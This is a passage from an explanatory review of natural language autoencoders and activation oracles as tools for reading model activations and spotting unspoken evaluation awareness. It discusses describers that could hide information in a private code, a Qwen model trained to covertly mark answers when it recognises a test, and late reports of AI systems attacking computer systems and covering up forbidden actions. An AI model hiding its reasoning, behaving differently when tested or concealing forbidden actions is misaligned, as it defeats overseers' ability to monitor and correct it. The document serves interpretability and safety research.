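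Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the describer could infer more than the activation contains. They also note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests, which they use only to compare NLAs with one another. But they argue that the describer sees a single activation and not the conversation, so it has less to infer from than a model answering a follow-up question such as "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?"

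*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared NLA descriptions with the answers of a publicly released activation oracle. In one game, a monitor had to pick the true account of what a model had done from several candidates, using only a description of an activation. Monitors did somewhat worse with the oracle's answer than with an NLA's description of the same activation. The oracle was also no better than the NLA on a task about whether the model had followed a hint. The oracle received one general request and no information about the candidates, so it may do better with a specific question.

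The two texts shared only a minority of their concepts. Both may have been accurate and described different parts of the activation, but the low overlap means that a single description is at best a partial account.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many plainly false statements. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text. For a text on Korean history, another named a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention.

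Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model extract the checkable claims from such descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims, such as the Korean source, were at least related to the text. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims rather than relying on a single detail.

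Deleting a false claim should hardly affect the rebuilder's reconstruction, because the claim doesn't reflect the activation. On average, deleting true claims did increase the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was false.

These rules of thumb come from claims about the *text*, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care most about claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, and there is no source text to check those against. It seems reasonable to assume that themes are more reliable than details here too, but nobody has shown this. A false theme could also recur at every token if the describer makes the same inference each time.

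More training doesn't seem to reduce the share of false claims, which stayed roughly constant while the FVE rose. The writing also got steadily worse, because the reward doesn't depend on writing quality. Informal trials suggest that taking the logarithm of the reconstruction error in the reward causes part of this decline, and that leaving out the logarithm gives better prose at the same FVE.

### The risk of a private code

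The describer and the rebuilder train together, so they could develop a code that human readers can't understand. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. A more dangerous possibility is a description that reads well but carries its information in word choice or paragraph order.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by changing the form of the descriptions but not their meaning, then measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. They shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the exact wording had carried the information, the French version should have been nearly useless for reconstruction.

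Two other changes to the description hurt reconstruction much more: summarising it in two or three sentences, and removing contradictory statements to make it coherent. Both delete content, so some loss is expected, but the second result shows that contradictory statements help to rebuild an activation. They may be there because several continuations were still possible, though a reader could easily mistake one of them for the model's conclusion.

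Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes but think that training would probably produce one if it went on long enough. The oracle lens has less of this risk because one of its two models stays fixed.

The describer may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger might be unable to name the trigger, even though a probe can detect it. An omission from a description is therefore no better evidence that the activations lack the information than an omission from a list of tokens.

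### Tests on open models

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can examine them. In a Neuronpedia blog post, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe an informal trial with an NLA for Gemma-3-27B. They gave the describer the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature instead of an activation. The describer sometimes produced a reasonable label that roughly matched the texts that activate the feature. Labeling features this way would be cheaper than having a leading model read those texts.

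Lin and Chanin also tried to score existing labels by running them through the rebuilder and comparing the result with the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, and they suspect that the two vectors need to be brought into the same range before being compared. A feature's direction isn't an activation, and Mayne and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also misread vectors unlike their training data. Lin and Chanin stress that the trial was unscientific and that they don't know why it sometimes works.

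A more rigorous check needs a case where the right answer is known for every prompt. Donnelly and colleagues built one for evaluation awareness by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that do this, then on examples from which another model had removed any discussion of tests or the sign.

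How often the model uses the sign depends strongly on what it is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the sign in 5% of answers. This rose to 94% when the system prompt announced an evaluation and fell to zero when the prompt said it was not an evaluation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model used the sign almost every time without any announcement.

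Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations. They compared ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring Jacobian lens readings for words about testing, and an activation oracle with the question of whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method just before the model starts to reason, where all three worked best overall:

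| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| **Median** | **0.66** | **0.72** | **0.63** |

On Triggers, none of the three methods was reliably better than guessing, and on EvalAwareBench the probe wasn't either. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the versions that did best on the same prompts. BBH is also unusually easy, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

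The oracle's special training added little. The original Qwen model, which lacked that training, had a median of 0.36 when given the same activation and the version of the question that worked best for the oracle. When the researchers let each model use its own best version, the original model's median was 0.58.

The activations may contain the information despite the weak results. The sign indicates whether the model recognised a test at some point, but the model may do so only after it starts reasoning, and a reading taken before then can't detect that. The sign also appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions, but slightly *less* often on prompts where it had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. A probe that correctly detects such suspicion would therefore score lower for doing so.

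The comparison didn't include an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that, across groups of transcripts, descriptions mention tests more often when a model has more evidence that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues asked for a correct verdict on each prompt, which is much harder but necessary for an alarm. Running an NLA on their model would be an obvious next step.

### What Anthropic uses the descriptions for

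NLAs take too much computation to run on everything a model writes. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. Probes and sparse autoencoders need only a few matrix multiplications per activation. Researchers using NLAs have to choose which parts of a transcript to describe, and they may miss the important part, as in the blackmail test.

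Demand for such tools is nevertheless growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

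Lindsey thinks the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in future audits to check for unspoken evaluation awareness.
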